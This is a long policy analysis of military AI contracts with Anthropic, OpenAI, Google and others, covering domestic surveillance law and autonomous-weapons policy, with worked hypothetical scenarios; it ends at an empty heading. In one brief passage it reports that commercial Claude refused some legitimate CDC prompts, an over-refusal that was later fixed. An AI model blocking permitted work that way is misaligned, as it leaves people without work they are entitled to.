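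The Department's best reply is that there are very few frontier developers. If all of them adopted the same two limits, the Department couldn't avoid those limits by switching suppliers, and a handful of executives would in effect have set military policy. That could happen one day, but by Hegseth's account it wasn't the situation in February 2026. He told Anthropic at their meeting that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns.

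OpenAI has also argued that existing law prevents abuse. It wrote that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it. The Department's refusal to sign a written ban looks suspicious if the ban would forbid only what it already considers illegal, but a ban might forbid more than that, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition. It might cover intelligence programmes that courts have allowed, and Anthropic could then claim a breach where the government's lawyers saw none.

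Even if the Department never intended any abuse, it had a reason to refuse, which was about who interprets the limit. Tillipman identifies this as the main difference between the two companies' approaches. Anthropic wanted prohibitions independent of the laws and policies that the government interprets, while OpenAI's are tied to them. The Department accepted OpenAI's extra surveillance wording within days, so it was evidently willing to accept written limits in that form. It may also have been close to agreement with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft and wrote "I think we are very close here".

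The Department bases its claim about danger to operations partly on a meeting of 4 December 2025. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. No commander would want to wait for that call. The Department's lawyers also cited a 2025 episode in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or negligence. Still, the episode shows that a supplier's safeguards can block legitimate work by accident.

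The court was not persuaded by the larger claim and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael remembers the telephone call correctly, it was a way to get permission to go beyond that policy, so it would have loosened the limits. Thayer (2026) gives the best answer on the Department's behalf in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He argues that a supplier embedded in military systems creates a risk because it can withhold its technology or set conditions on its use, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

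Thayer is persuasive about a supplier that wants to approve operations one at a time, but much less so about a fixed prohibition, because commanders know about it in advance and can plan to use another tool.

### The case for limits beyond the law

Anthropic first argues that the law has fallen behind. Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that current statutes don't deal with the change. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), made a related argument in a brief to the D.C. Circuit about how much data the Department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. When analysts had to read files one at a time, their slowness protected people without any statute having to mention it, and an AI model removes that protection without any change in the law.

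The Department's supporters can answer that out-of-date law is a matter for Congress, and that Anthropic has no mandate to fill the gap. That objection would apply if Anthropic were trying to make rules for everyone, but it was setting terms for its own product, and other suppliers remained free to offer different ones. Anthropic also limited weapons use because it believed Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. This reason would hold even if every statute were up to date, and a developer often knows things about its model's failures that a customer doesn't. However, the Department also tests models itself and might reasonably prefer its own results.

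The Department can also change its own policy without a vote in Congress. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told the Department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, warns that powers to waive rules are growing while the acquisition workforce that should use them carefully is shrinking.

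Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, makes the same case about legal interpretation in a comment on the civilian draft clause. It argues that "any lawful use" is only as stable as the current administration's view of what is lawful, and that such views tend to expand. Its examples, from the Obama years, include wider foreign-intelligence surveillance and the "disposition matrix", a classified database for tracking and killing or capturing terrorism suspects. ARI is right about the instability but overstates the tendency to expand. In 2015, for instance, Congress ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

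Company policies aren't very stable either. Biddle notes that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year later. Voters had no say in either change. These changes are a strong reason not to rely on usage policies that a company can edit on its website, but a weaker reason to doubt limits in a signed contract, which neither side can rewrite alone.

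The last argument is that if the government's lawyers decide in a classified memo that a use is legal, nobody outside can check their reasoning. The Department's defenders can point to inspectors general and congressional committees with access to secrets, and to lawyers correcting one another. The Office of Legal Counsel, for example, withdrew its 2002 memo on torture, which had defined the term very narrowly. But it did so in 2004, after the memo had leaked to the press, so the withdrawal is doubtful evidence that lawyers correct one another in secret.

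Anthropic's terms would not have solved the problem of secret interpretations either. The company couldn't see how the Department used Claude, so it was no better able than anyone else to discover one. Its terms would have given it grounds to complain if the facts came out some other way.

ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarises Daniel Castro's argument that Congress should decide about surveillance powers and autonomous weapons, rather than officials applying pressure or companies writing contracts. Tillipman likewise wants answers from Congress and the courts. This is the best of the three positions in principle, because a statute is public, is passed by elected people and binds the customer whichever supplier it uses. But it also requires a lot from Congress. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026)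 describes a bill that would order new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance. Until Congress goes further, the contracts and the government's own lawyers will settle these questions.

### Does OpenAI's contract freeze the law?

OpenAI says its contract addresses the worry about changing rules by referring to laws and policies "as they exist today". If this is right, its clauses are much stronger than an ordinary lawful-use clause.

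The published text gives the claim little support. The only dated authority, Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023, appears in a sentence requiring the Department to verify and test AI in autonomous systems before deployment. The limit on directing autonomous weapons is in the previous sentence and applies wherever law, regulation or policy "requires human control". That sentence has no date, and its present tense suggests that it refers to the rules in force at the time of use.

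The surveillance clauses are no firmer. They cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the years are part of the statutes' names and don't tie the contract to the original texts, which Congress has amended many times. Other phrases, such as "applicable DoD directives" and "other applicable law", suggest the opposite of what OpenAI claims. The sentence added in March begins with "consistent with applicable laws". Axios reported that the parties had agreed on that addition by 3 March but hadn't formally signed it.

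In OpenAI's favor, US courts often presume that parties sign a contract with the law of the day in mind, and they can be reluctant to read later changes into it. A judge might also give weight to OpenAI's public explanation, which the Department doesn't seem to have contradicted. But the dated directive weakens the argument, because it shows that the drafters knew how to specify a version and did so only once. An unpublished clause could still freeze the other rules too. Tillipman notes that, without the full agreement, the public can't assess how the freeze works or who would enforce it.

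Even a complete freeze would fix only the wording of the statutes and directives, which is decent protection against a rewritten directive but poor protection against a new interpretation by the government's lawyers. A new opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel can make a use "lawful" overnight without any change to a statute. Similarly, if the Barrier Removal Board exempts one project from a rule, the rule remains on the books, and the two sides could argue about whether policy still "requires" anything of that project.

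### An example: the Department relaxes a policy

Suppose that when the companies signed, Department policy required a person to approve every target before an armed drone struck it. (This rule is invented, and the real policy is more flexible.) A year later the Secretary drops the requirement for one type of drone. Congress changes nothing, and the Department's lawyers conclude that the law of war permits the new practice. A unit then wants a language model in a classified data centre to choose targets and direct the drones without a person approving each strike. Such a policy change is quite possible, since Michael told a Senate hearing in May that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University.

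The only publicly known term of the classified-network agreements with SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle is "lawful operational use". If "lawful" refers only to the law itself, the contract never prohibited the strikes; only the Department's internal rule did. If "lawful" also includes policy, the contract prohibited them for a year but no longer does. Under either reading, the unit may now carry out the strikes, unless one of these companies has negotiated an unreported limit.

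Google's contract reportedly says the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". That sentence doesn't mention Department policy, so the policy change wouldn't alter its meaning. Google could argue that letting a model select targets with no human approval can't be appropriate. The Department could answer that its new policy shows what is appropriate for this drone. Since the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, the Department's view would probably prevail in practice.

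Whether OpenAI's contract allows this use depends on which version of the rules applies. If the limit follows current policy, it disappears along with the requirement for human approval, and the unit may use the model. If OpenAI is right that the contract preserves the rules of February 2026, the use is a breach. OpenAI could then end the agreement, but it would learn about the strikes only after they had happened, if at all. OpenAI also says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies them only through the cloud. If that technical protection works, it applies under either reading of the contract.

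Anthropic's earlier terms would have prohibited the use both before and after the change, because they banned lethal autonomous warfare whatever the Department's policy was. The Department would have needed Anthropic to agree to an exception. A unit that went ahead without one would have breached the contract, though Anthropic had no technical means of stopping it.

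## Surveillance of people in the United States

A company that accepts a lawful-use clause relies on surveillance law to keep the military from using its model to surveil Americans. That law comes from the Constitution, statutes, an executive order and the Department's own procedures. Most of it regulates how the government obtains information. Much less of it covers how analysts use information they already have, which is the work language models do best.

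### The rules that apply to the military

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, which usually means the government needs a judge's warrant. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a list of the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, for records showing where a phone had been over days or months. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the exception to a few hours of such data, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Police looking for a robber had used a warrant to get Google's records of phones near a credit union. The Court held that this was a search but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

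The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Under Title I, officials who want to tap someone's phone or email must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies require US companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but when a foreign target writes to an American, they get that exchange too, which lawyers call incidental collection.

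Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence work that FISA doesn't reach, including most collection abroad. It allows agencies to collect and keep information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Department's procedures are in DoD Manual 5240.01, which officials updated in 2016 for the first time in 34 years, according to ExecutiveGov. An intelligence unit needs an authorised mission before it collects information on a US person. It must tailor its searches to keep out irrelevant material about Americans, and it may not collect information solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. But the manual doesn't require a judge's approval to search data that a unit already has, and the Secretary and the Attorney General can rewrite it without Congress.

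The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The exceptions are broad. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops to put down a rebellion, or to enforce federal law where ordinary means have failed. Other statutes let the military lend equipment to the police and share information it came across in normal operations. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the administration had broken the Act by using troops for crowd control and traffic blockades in Los Angeles, and the government appealed. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the department's directive on helping civil authorities as current policy in August 2026.

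### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued because existing court orders remain in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The FISA court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March, which allows collection until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a Title I order for each target. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so it could hardly continue in its present form.

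Intelligence officials want Congress to restore the power before then. Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Opponents want to require a warrant before officials search the collected messages for information about Americans. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires one. A federal judge in New York supported the view that it does in December 2024, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has rejected that view, according to Brookings. The SAFE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would let officials run such a search but require a court order before they read the messages it returned (The Washington Times, 2026).

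These changes in the law alter what a lawful-use clause permits, without any amendment to the contract. If Congress adds a warrant requirement, some uses of a model that are lawful today will become unlawful. The law could also loosen. In June, two Republican committee chairs urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap the lapse would leave.

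### Data the government can buy

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell the records. A typical file lists times and coordinates for each phone under an advertising ID, without the owner's name. But the addresses where a phone is kept at night and during working hours are usually enough to identify its owner. Brokers also sell browsing histories and financial details. The government calls all this "commercially available information", and any agency with the funds can buy it.

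None of the rules above clearly prevents the purchase. A broker sells existing records, so buying them doesn't involve intercepting communications in the way FISA regulates. The Department's manual defines publicly available information to include anything the public can buy, so a broker's file qualifies just as a newspaper does. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy data. The agency said its staff had searched location data for phones in the United States five times in two and a half years, with special approval each time.

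*Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, because the Court has now recognised a privacy interest in even a few hours of location records. But the ruling, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), says the police intruded on that interest when they "demand[ed]" the information from Google. A broker that sells records isn't responding to a demand, so the government's lawyers can go on treating purchases as lawful until a court rejects the distinction. That could take years, because outsiders rarely learn of a particular purchase.

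The intelligence agencies have internal rules for bought data. A 2024 framework calls for extra safeguards for the most sensitive kinds, and US Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) applied it to that service's intelligence staff in May. The framework is still in use, but it is policy rather than law, and it doesn't require a warrant. A bill to require one, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The SAFE Act would also close this gap. Until a similar bill becomes law, a military unit can hold detailed records on millions of Americans who aren't suspected of anything, without going to court, and using those records will usually count as lawful.

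### Anthropic's argument and the Department's reply

Anthropic's case for limiting surveillance centered on data the government can buy. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) noted that the government can purchase records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

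Suppose an agency holds location data, browsing records and public posts. An AI model could use the location data to find the address where a phone is kept overnight, then use property records to match that address to a name. Two phones that are often at the same address overnight suggest a couple, and weekly visits to a clinic suggest an illness. The model could then match the person's writing to an anonymous account, read several years of posts and draft a page on the person's politics. None of these steps involves a wiretap or a search warrant. A model could repeat for a whole city the work an analyst could do by hand for one suspect.

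Data firms and government contractors were joining databases long before language models existed, so not all of this capability is new. But older systems worked best with tidy records that shared a name or number. Language models can also read free text and guess at connections at low cost. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court was troubled by how much a long location record reveals in aggregate. Amodei extends that concern from location records to all kinds of records.

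According to OpenAI, the Department replied that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that it was not planning any. But US law has no category of "mass domestic surveillance". The rules in FISA and the executive order depend on whom the government targets, where it collects and whether it obtains the contents of messages, and mostly not on how many people are affected. Buying data on the movements of ten million Americans generally isn't "electronic surveillance" as FISA defines the term, even though tapping one American's phone without a court order can be a crime. The 2015 ban on "bulk" collection applies only under certain statutes and does not cover purchases.

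People can sincerely disagree about what counts as mass surveillance. The government regards Section 702 surveillance as targeted because an analyst selected each of the 349,823 targets, while critics consider it mass surveillance because the database also contains the messages of every American who wrote to those targets. A Department official could therefore believe that mass surveillance is illegal and still regard analyzing purchased data as ordinary work.

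There is some evidence that the Department wanted to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in the talks to let Claude handle material collected under FISA if it didn't have to do this analysis. The Department made concessions elsewhere but insisted on the analysis. This account rests partly on unnamed private sources. If it is accurate, the assurance that no mass surveillance was planned is true only under a narrow definition of the term.

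But the Department agreed within days to wording from OpenAI that appears to rule out the same analysis. A Pentagon official told Axios that this showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Both accounts could be true if the Department trusted OpenAI more, or if its lawyers thought the new wording prohibited less than it seems to.

### OpenAI's surveillance clauses

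OpenAI's February clauses added almost nothing to existing law. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" left out purchased data, as critics noticed at once. It was also weak for the data it did cover, because every official programme has some constraint, even if only a stated purpose and a signed form. The text also ruled out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", so it prohibited only what was already illegal.

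The first sentence of the March addition bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. Because it omits the word "mass", it covers surveillance of even a single person, which makes it broader than OpenAI's own red line and Anthropic's old terms. The second sentence records the Department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased personal data. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, thought this was stricter than current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyse such data freely.

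Carson also imagined how an unscrupulous government lawyer would get around it. The lawyer would argue that "surveillance" in FISA means roughly the interception of communications, so analysing bought data would not count. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following someone over time, so a one-off question, such as who went to a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York, would not count either.

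The argument about "surveillance" is the weaker of these. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", while OpenAI's clause uses the plain word. The clause also lists the use of commercial data as one way of carrying out the prohibited activity. Listing it would be pointless if such use could never qualify, and courts try not to read contract terms that way. The argument about one-off searches is stronger, because a single query is a poor fit for "tracking" or "monitoring", and OpenAI would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "surveillance" to cover it.

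The March text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". If those words limit the ban to what the law already prohibits, the amendment adds no restriction. The reference to purchased data counts against that reading, because the parties agreed that the ban covers an activity that is generally legal.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" probably matter more. An analyst who searches for a foreigner in a file full of Americans' data knows that the model will process that data, though that isn't the aim. The search is allowed if "intentionally" refers to the aim, but it is a breach if knowledge is enough. Surveillance law has long distinguished the target from people whose data is collected incidentally, and the Department's lawyers would surely read the clause with that distinction in mind.

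The clause also leaves out many people who live in the United States, because foreign students, temporary workers and people without legal status are generally not "U.S. persons". The Fourth Amendment may protect them, and Title I of FISA does to a degree, but OpenAI's contract adds no further protection.

OpenAI has separately said that the NSA and the Department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. This is a substantial limit if it holds, because those agencies do most of the Department's surveillance. But every combatant command also has its own intelligence staff, which the statement doesn't clearly cover. The statement also doesn't stop the NSA from sending its reports to an office that uses the model.

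Nothing public suggests that the May agreements changed any of this. The Department's announcement named intelligence as one of the purposes for all eight companies together, and OpenAI has not announced new surveillance terms since March. The parties probably signed the March addition, since OpenAI presents it as part of the agreement, but no released document confirms that it is in force. The released classified-network contract predates it. In September, OpenAI's spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement rules out "mass domestic surveillance", which is the original red line rather than the broader March wording.

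In the three cases that follow, the user works on the intelligence staff of a combatant command, so OpenAI's statement about the NSA doesn't settle whether the use is allowed. Anthropic's wording comes from its earlier terms. For the companies whose only known term is "lawful operational use", a use is allowed if it is lawful.

### A million phones and one foreign agent

An analyst has a data broker's location records for a million phones around Washington. A foreign intelligence officer is thought to have visited two car parks on certain evenings, so the analyst asks the model which phones were at both. The model finds three. One may be the officer's, and the other two belong to Americans who live nearby.

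On the government's current view, this is lawful because nobody intercepted a message, the mission is counterintelligence, and the analyst tailored the search to two places and times. A court might one day apply *Chatrie* to such a purchase, but this one is unlikely to reach a court.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" covers this case. Its policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, and the analyst was looking for one foreigner. But the model searched the movements of a million people, nearly all of them innocent, using the kind of data Amodei had complained about. Anthropic would probably have objected, given what it reportedly refused in the negotiations. The Department would have replied that a search for one spy is the opposite of mass surveillance, and as far as anyone knows, the contract had no definition that would settle the dispute.

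OpenAI's February wording permits the search because the data was for sale and its purpose constrained the search. The March wording covers purchased data, but the Department can say that it wasn't deliberately tracking any US person. That is a reasonable reading of the initial search, but not if the analyst then asks where the two Americans work and whom they meet, because the model would then be deliberately tracking known individuals.

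The reported sentence in Google's agreement applies only to "domestic mass surveillance". If its phrase about human oversight covers surveillance as well as weapons, the analyst's supervision may be enough to satisfy it. Otherwise, Google could make the same argument about "mass" that Anthropic would have made, but Google's sentence uses a weaker verb than Anthropic's and Google has no right to veto the decision.

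### Americans' messages in a foreigner's inbox

Special forces seize an arms dealer's laptop abroad. It holds two years of emails, including exchanges with forty people in the United States. An officer asks the model to summarise all the emails.

The seizure is lawful, and the Department's procedures allow staff to review the collected material for foreign intelligence, subject to limits on keeping and sharing details about Americans. All three companies' terms also permit the basic summary. Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis, OpenAI's clause doesn't cover incidental surveillance, and forty people are unlikely to count as a "mass" under Google's wording.

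The answers differ if the officer then asks for a profile of each of the forty people. OpenAI's March wording is the strictest here because the request is deliberate and concerns named US persons, although the Department could argue that reading messages it already holds isn't "surveillance". Anthropic and Google would have to show that forty profiles amount to mass surveillance, and would probably fail.

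The stakes are higher with a Section 702 database, which holds the communications of hundreds of thousands of targets. Within the Department, only the NSA has access to the raw data, so OpenAI's March statement should keep its models away from it. The other suppliers have no known exclusion of this kind. *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that AI could get around the safeguards on this data. The limits apply when an official searches for an American by name, email address or a similar identifier. A model that analyses the whole database uses no such identifier, so the government could claim that no restricted search took place.

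The government could make the argument Goitein describes, but it might lose. The statute's definition of a query covers using terms to retrieve Americans' communications, and a court could decide that a prompt is a set of terms. Her point still undermines a statistic that the programme's defenders favour, because a count of searches means little if one prompt can cover everyone. They cite the fall in the FBI's searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

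Anthropic's terms would apply most clearly here. Searching a database of this size for information about Americans is mass surveillance by any ordinary definition, whether or not a court has approved the collection. Google's wording leads to the same conclusion only if human oversight does not excuse the practice.

### Troops at a protest

The president sends soldiers to guard a federal courthouse during a large demonstration. Their intelligence officer asks the model to read public posts and estimate the size and route of the march. Later, the officer asks it to identify the organisers, map their contacts and draft a list for the police.

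The estimate is probably lawful as a way of protecting the troops. The list is much more doubtful, because it comes close to using the military for law enforcement and the Department's manual forbids intelligence units to collect information solely to monitor protected speech. The president could remove the first objection by invoking the Insurrection Act, which would let the troops help enforce the law. People on the list would struggle to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by protesters whom Army agents had watched, because they couldn't show that the programme had done them any specific harm.

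OpenAI's terms give the organisers the most protection. The February sentence on law enforcement stops protecting them once the Insurrection Act applies, but the March sentence has no such exception beyond its opening reference to applicable laws, and nobody could describe a map of named organisers' contacts as accidental. The Department might argue that the law enforcement sentence should prevail because it is more specific. OpenAI could make a good case that the March sentence should prevail because it came later and both sides wrote it to remove doubt. OpenAI would still have to learn of the request, perhaps through the classifiers it says it runs to detect misuse.

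Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is less useful in this case, because it might cover reading the posts of a hundred thousand marchers but probably doesn't cover building files on a dozen organisers. No published Anthropic term deals with domestic law enforcement. Google's wording has the same weakness, and an officer who reviewed the list before sending it could claim to have provided the human oversight.

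## Autonomous weapons and decisions to use force

Anthropic's other red line was lethal autonomous warfare. No US statute bans weapons that choose their own targets, so the main limits under a lawful-use clause come from the law of war and the Department's own policy, Directive 3000.09.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, which may be a single target or a "specific target group". A missile that an officer sends after a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous.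 A drone ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

The people in charge of either kind must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the previous version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Department policy. It doesn't appear in the 2023 version either.

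OpenAI's contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The directive instead requires human judgement, which a commander might exercise once, at launch, so the Department's lawyers could argue that the directive never triggers the ban. OpenAI could answer that the clause must refer to some existing requirement and that the directive is the obvious candidate. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the ban would cover only weapons that fail the directive's standard, and Department policy already rules those out.

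Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before being fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds the research and engineering post, so he also helps decide which autonomous weapons the Department develops.

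At the first stage, the reviewers check that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intends, and will stop or request instructions if it can't. They also look at the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the plans for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. That could become a burden for a weapon built on a frontier model, which developers replace often.

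Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, with the same restriction to objects
- autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

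The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms, so an AI agent that chose which enemy computers to attack would need no approval under it. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the human-judgement standard and the law of war still apply.

The directive thus regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to a description Breaking Defense quoted when the directive was released. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is in practice because the Department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*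 (2026).

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It leaves open whether the human-judgement standard should change. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons the Department had fielded too fast.

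No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, although the Department could be using one internally. The analysis below therefore relies on the 2023 text. The Department is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. It wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

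Congress may give "appropriate levels of human judgment" a firmer meaning. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise systems, step in and take manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee evidently wants more of these weapons under tighter rules.

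### The law-of-war duties

Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to comply with the law of war. That law applies whatever tool an attacker uses, and no contract can waive it. It imposes three main duties on people who plan and carry out attacks.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, so a man with a rifle may be a lawful target, or he may be a protected civilian, such as a farmer guarding his sheep.

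The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander expects. The law provides no formula for this, so someone has to weigh, for example, the value of destroying a radio mast against the danger to the family next door.

Precaution means doing what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm, such as waiting until a street is empty or choosing a smaller bomb. Attackers must also call off a strike if they learn the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the situation, since a crew under rocket fire may have only seconds to check a target, while planners preparing the first day of a campaign may have weeks.

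A model can supply facts for all these decisions, but legal responsibility stays with the people who order and carry out the attack. If an officer relies on a model's output, the question is whether that reliance was reasonable given what the officer knew about the model and could have checked.

### Three roles for a language model

A model might first summarise intelligence, for example by reading sixty reports about a compound and writing that a known bomb-maker visited twice. In this role it is ordinary office software, and the directive doesn't apply to it because it isn't a weapon.

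A model might also propose or rank targets, for instance by putting the compound third on a list of forty. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can cue potential targets and prioritise selected ones without senior review, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. If separate planning software does the ranking, the Department may not regard it as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the most important gap in the present definitions, because such software can influence thousands of strikes without being attached to any one weapon.

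Finally, a model might direct a weapon by choosing the compound and sending a drone to destroy it. If no operator has selected that target, the drone and the model together form an autonomous weapon system, and the senior review normally applies.

These roles are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If a model's summary omits a report of children on a building's upper floor, the omission can cause the same deaths as a bad targeting decision, even though an officer approved the strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Just Security complains that people routinely treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as interchangeable. OpenAI's contract cites a directive that defines its terms, but no definitions are public for the limits in Google's reported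 contract or Anthropic's earlier one.

Google also entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms, work that would have fallen between proposing targets and directing weapons. It withdrew in February. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that the company officially blamed a lack of resources, but that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to internal records. A model that converts "strike the three trucks at the bridge" into code leaves the choice of target to the speaker, but an order to "destroy any air defences you find" requires the software to choose.

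### Reported use in operations

In the best-known report, the Wall Street Journal wrote in March that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's model in its bombing campaign in Iran, including for "target identification", as Biddle recounts. That phrase could mean that the model searched reports for mentions of a site, or that it proposed the site as a target. It doesn't establish that the model chose anything without a person's approval.

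If people did approve the targets, this use did not cross Anthropic's red line. Amodei wrote in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". When Bloomberg News asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. No public evidence shows whether Claude played a part in that strike.

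The Maven Smart System is the most likely place for such use. It contained Claude, and according to Michael, users have since tried ChatGPT and Grok there. But no released record shows what a language model did in Maven before a particular strike, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or how often it was wrong. Maven also contains older image-recognition software, so a report that Maven helped find a target doesn't prove that a language model did.

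The New York Times described fully autonomous drones in August. According to Biddle, machine-learning software on NVIDIA chips guided them. This is evidence that such weapons are in use, but not that a language model flew them. The chips do not establish a link to NVIDIA's May agreement either, because the company sells chips for many unrelated purposes. On the public evidence, language models have helped with targeting in 2026, but nobody has documented one directing a weapon.

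### Anthropic's reliability argument

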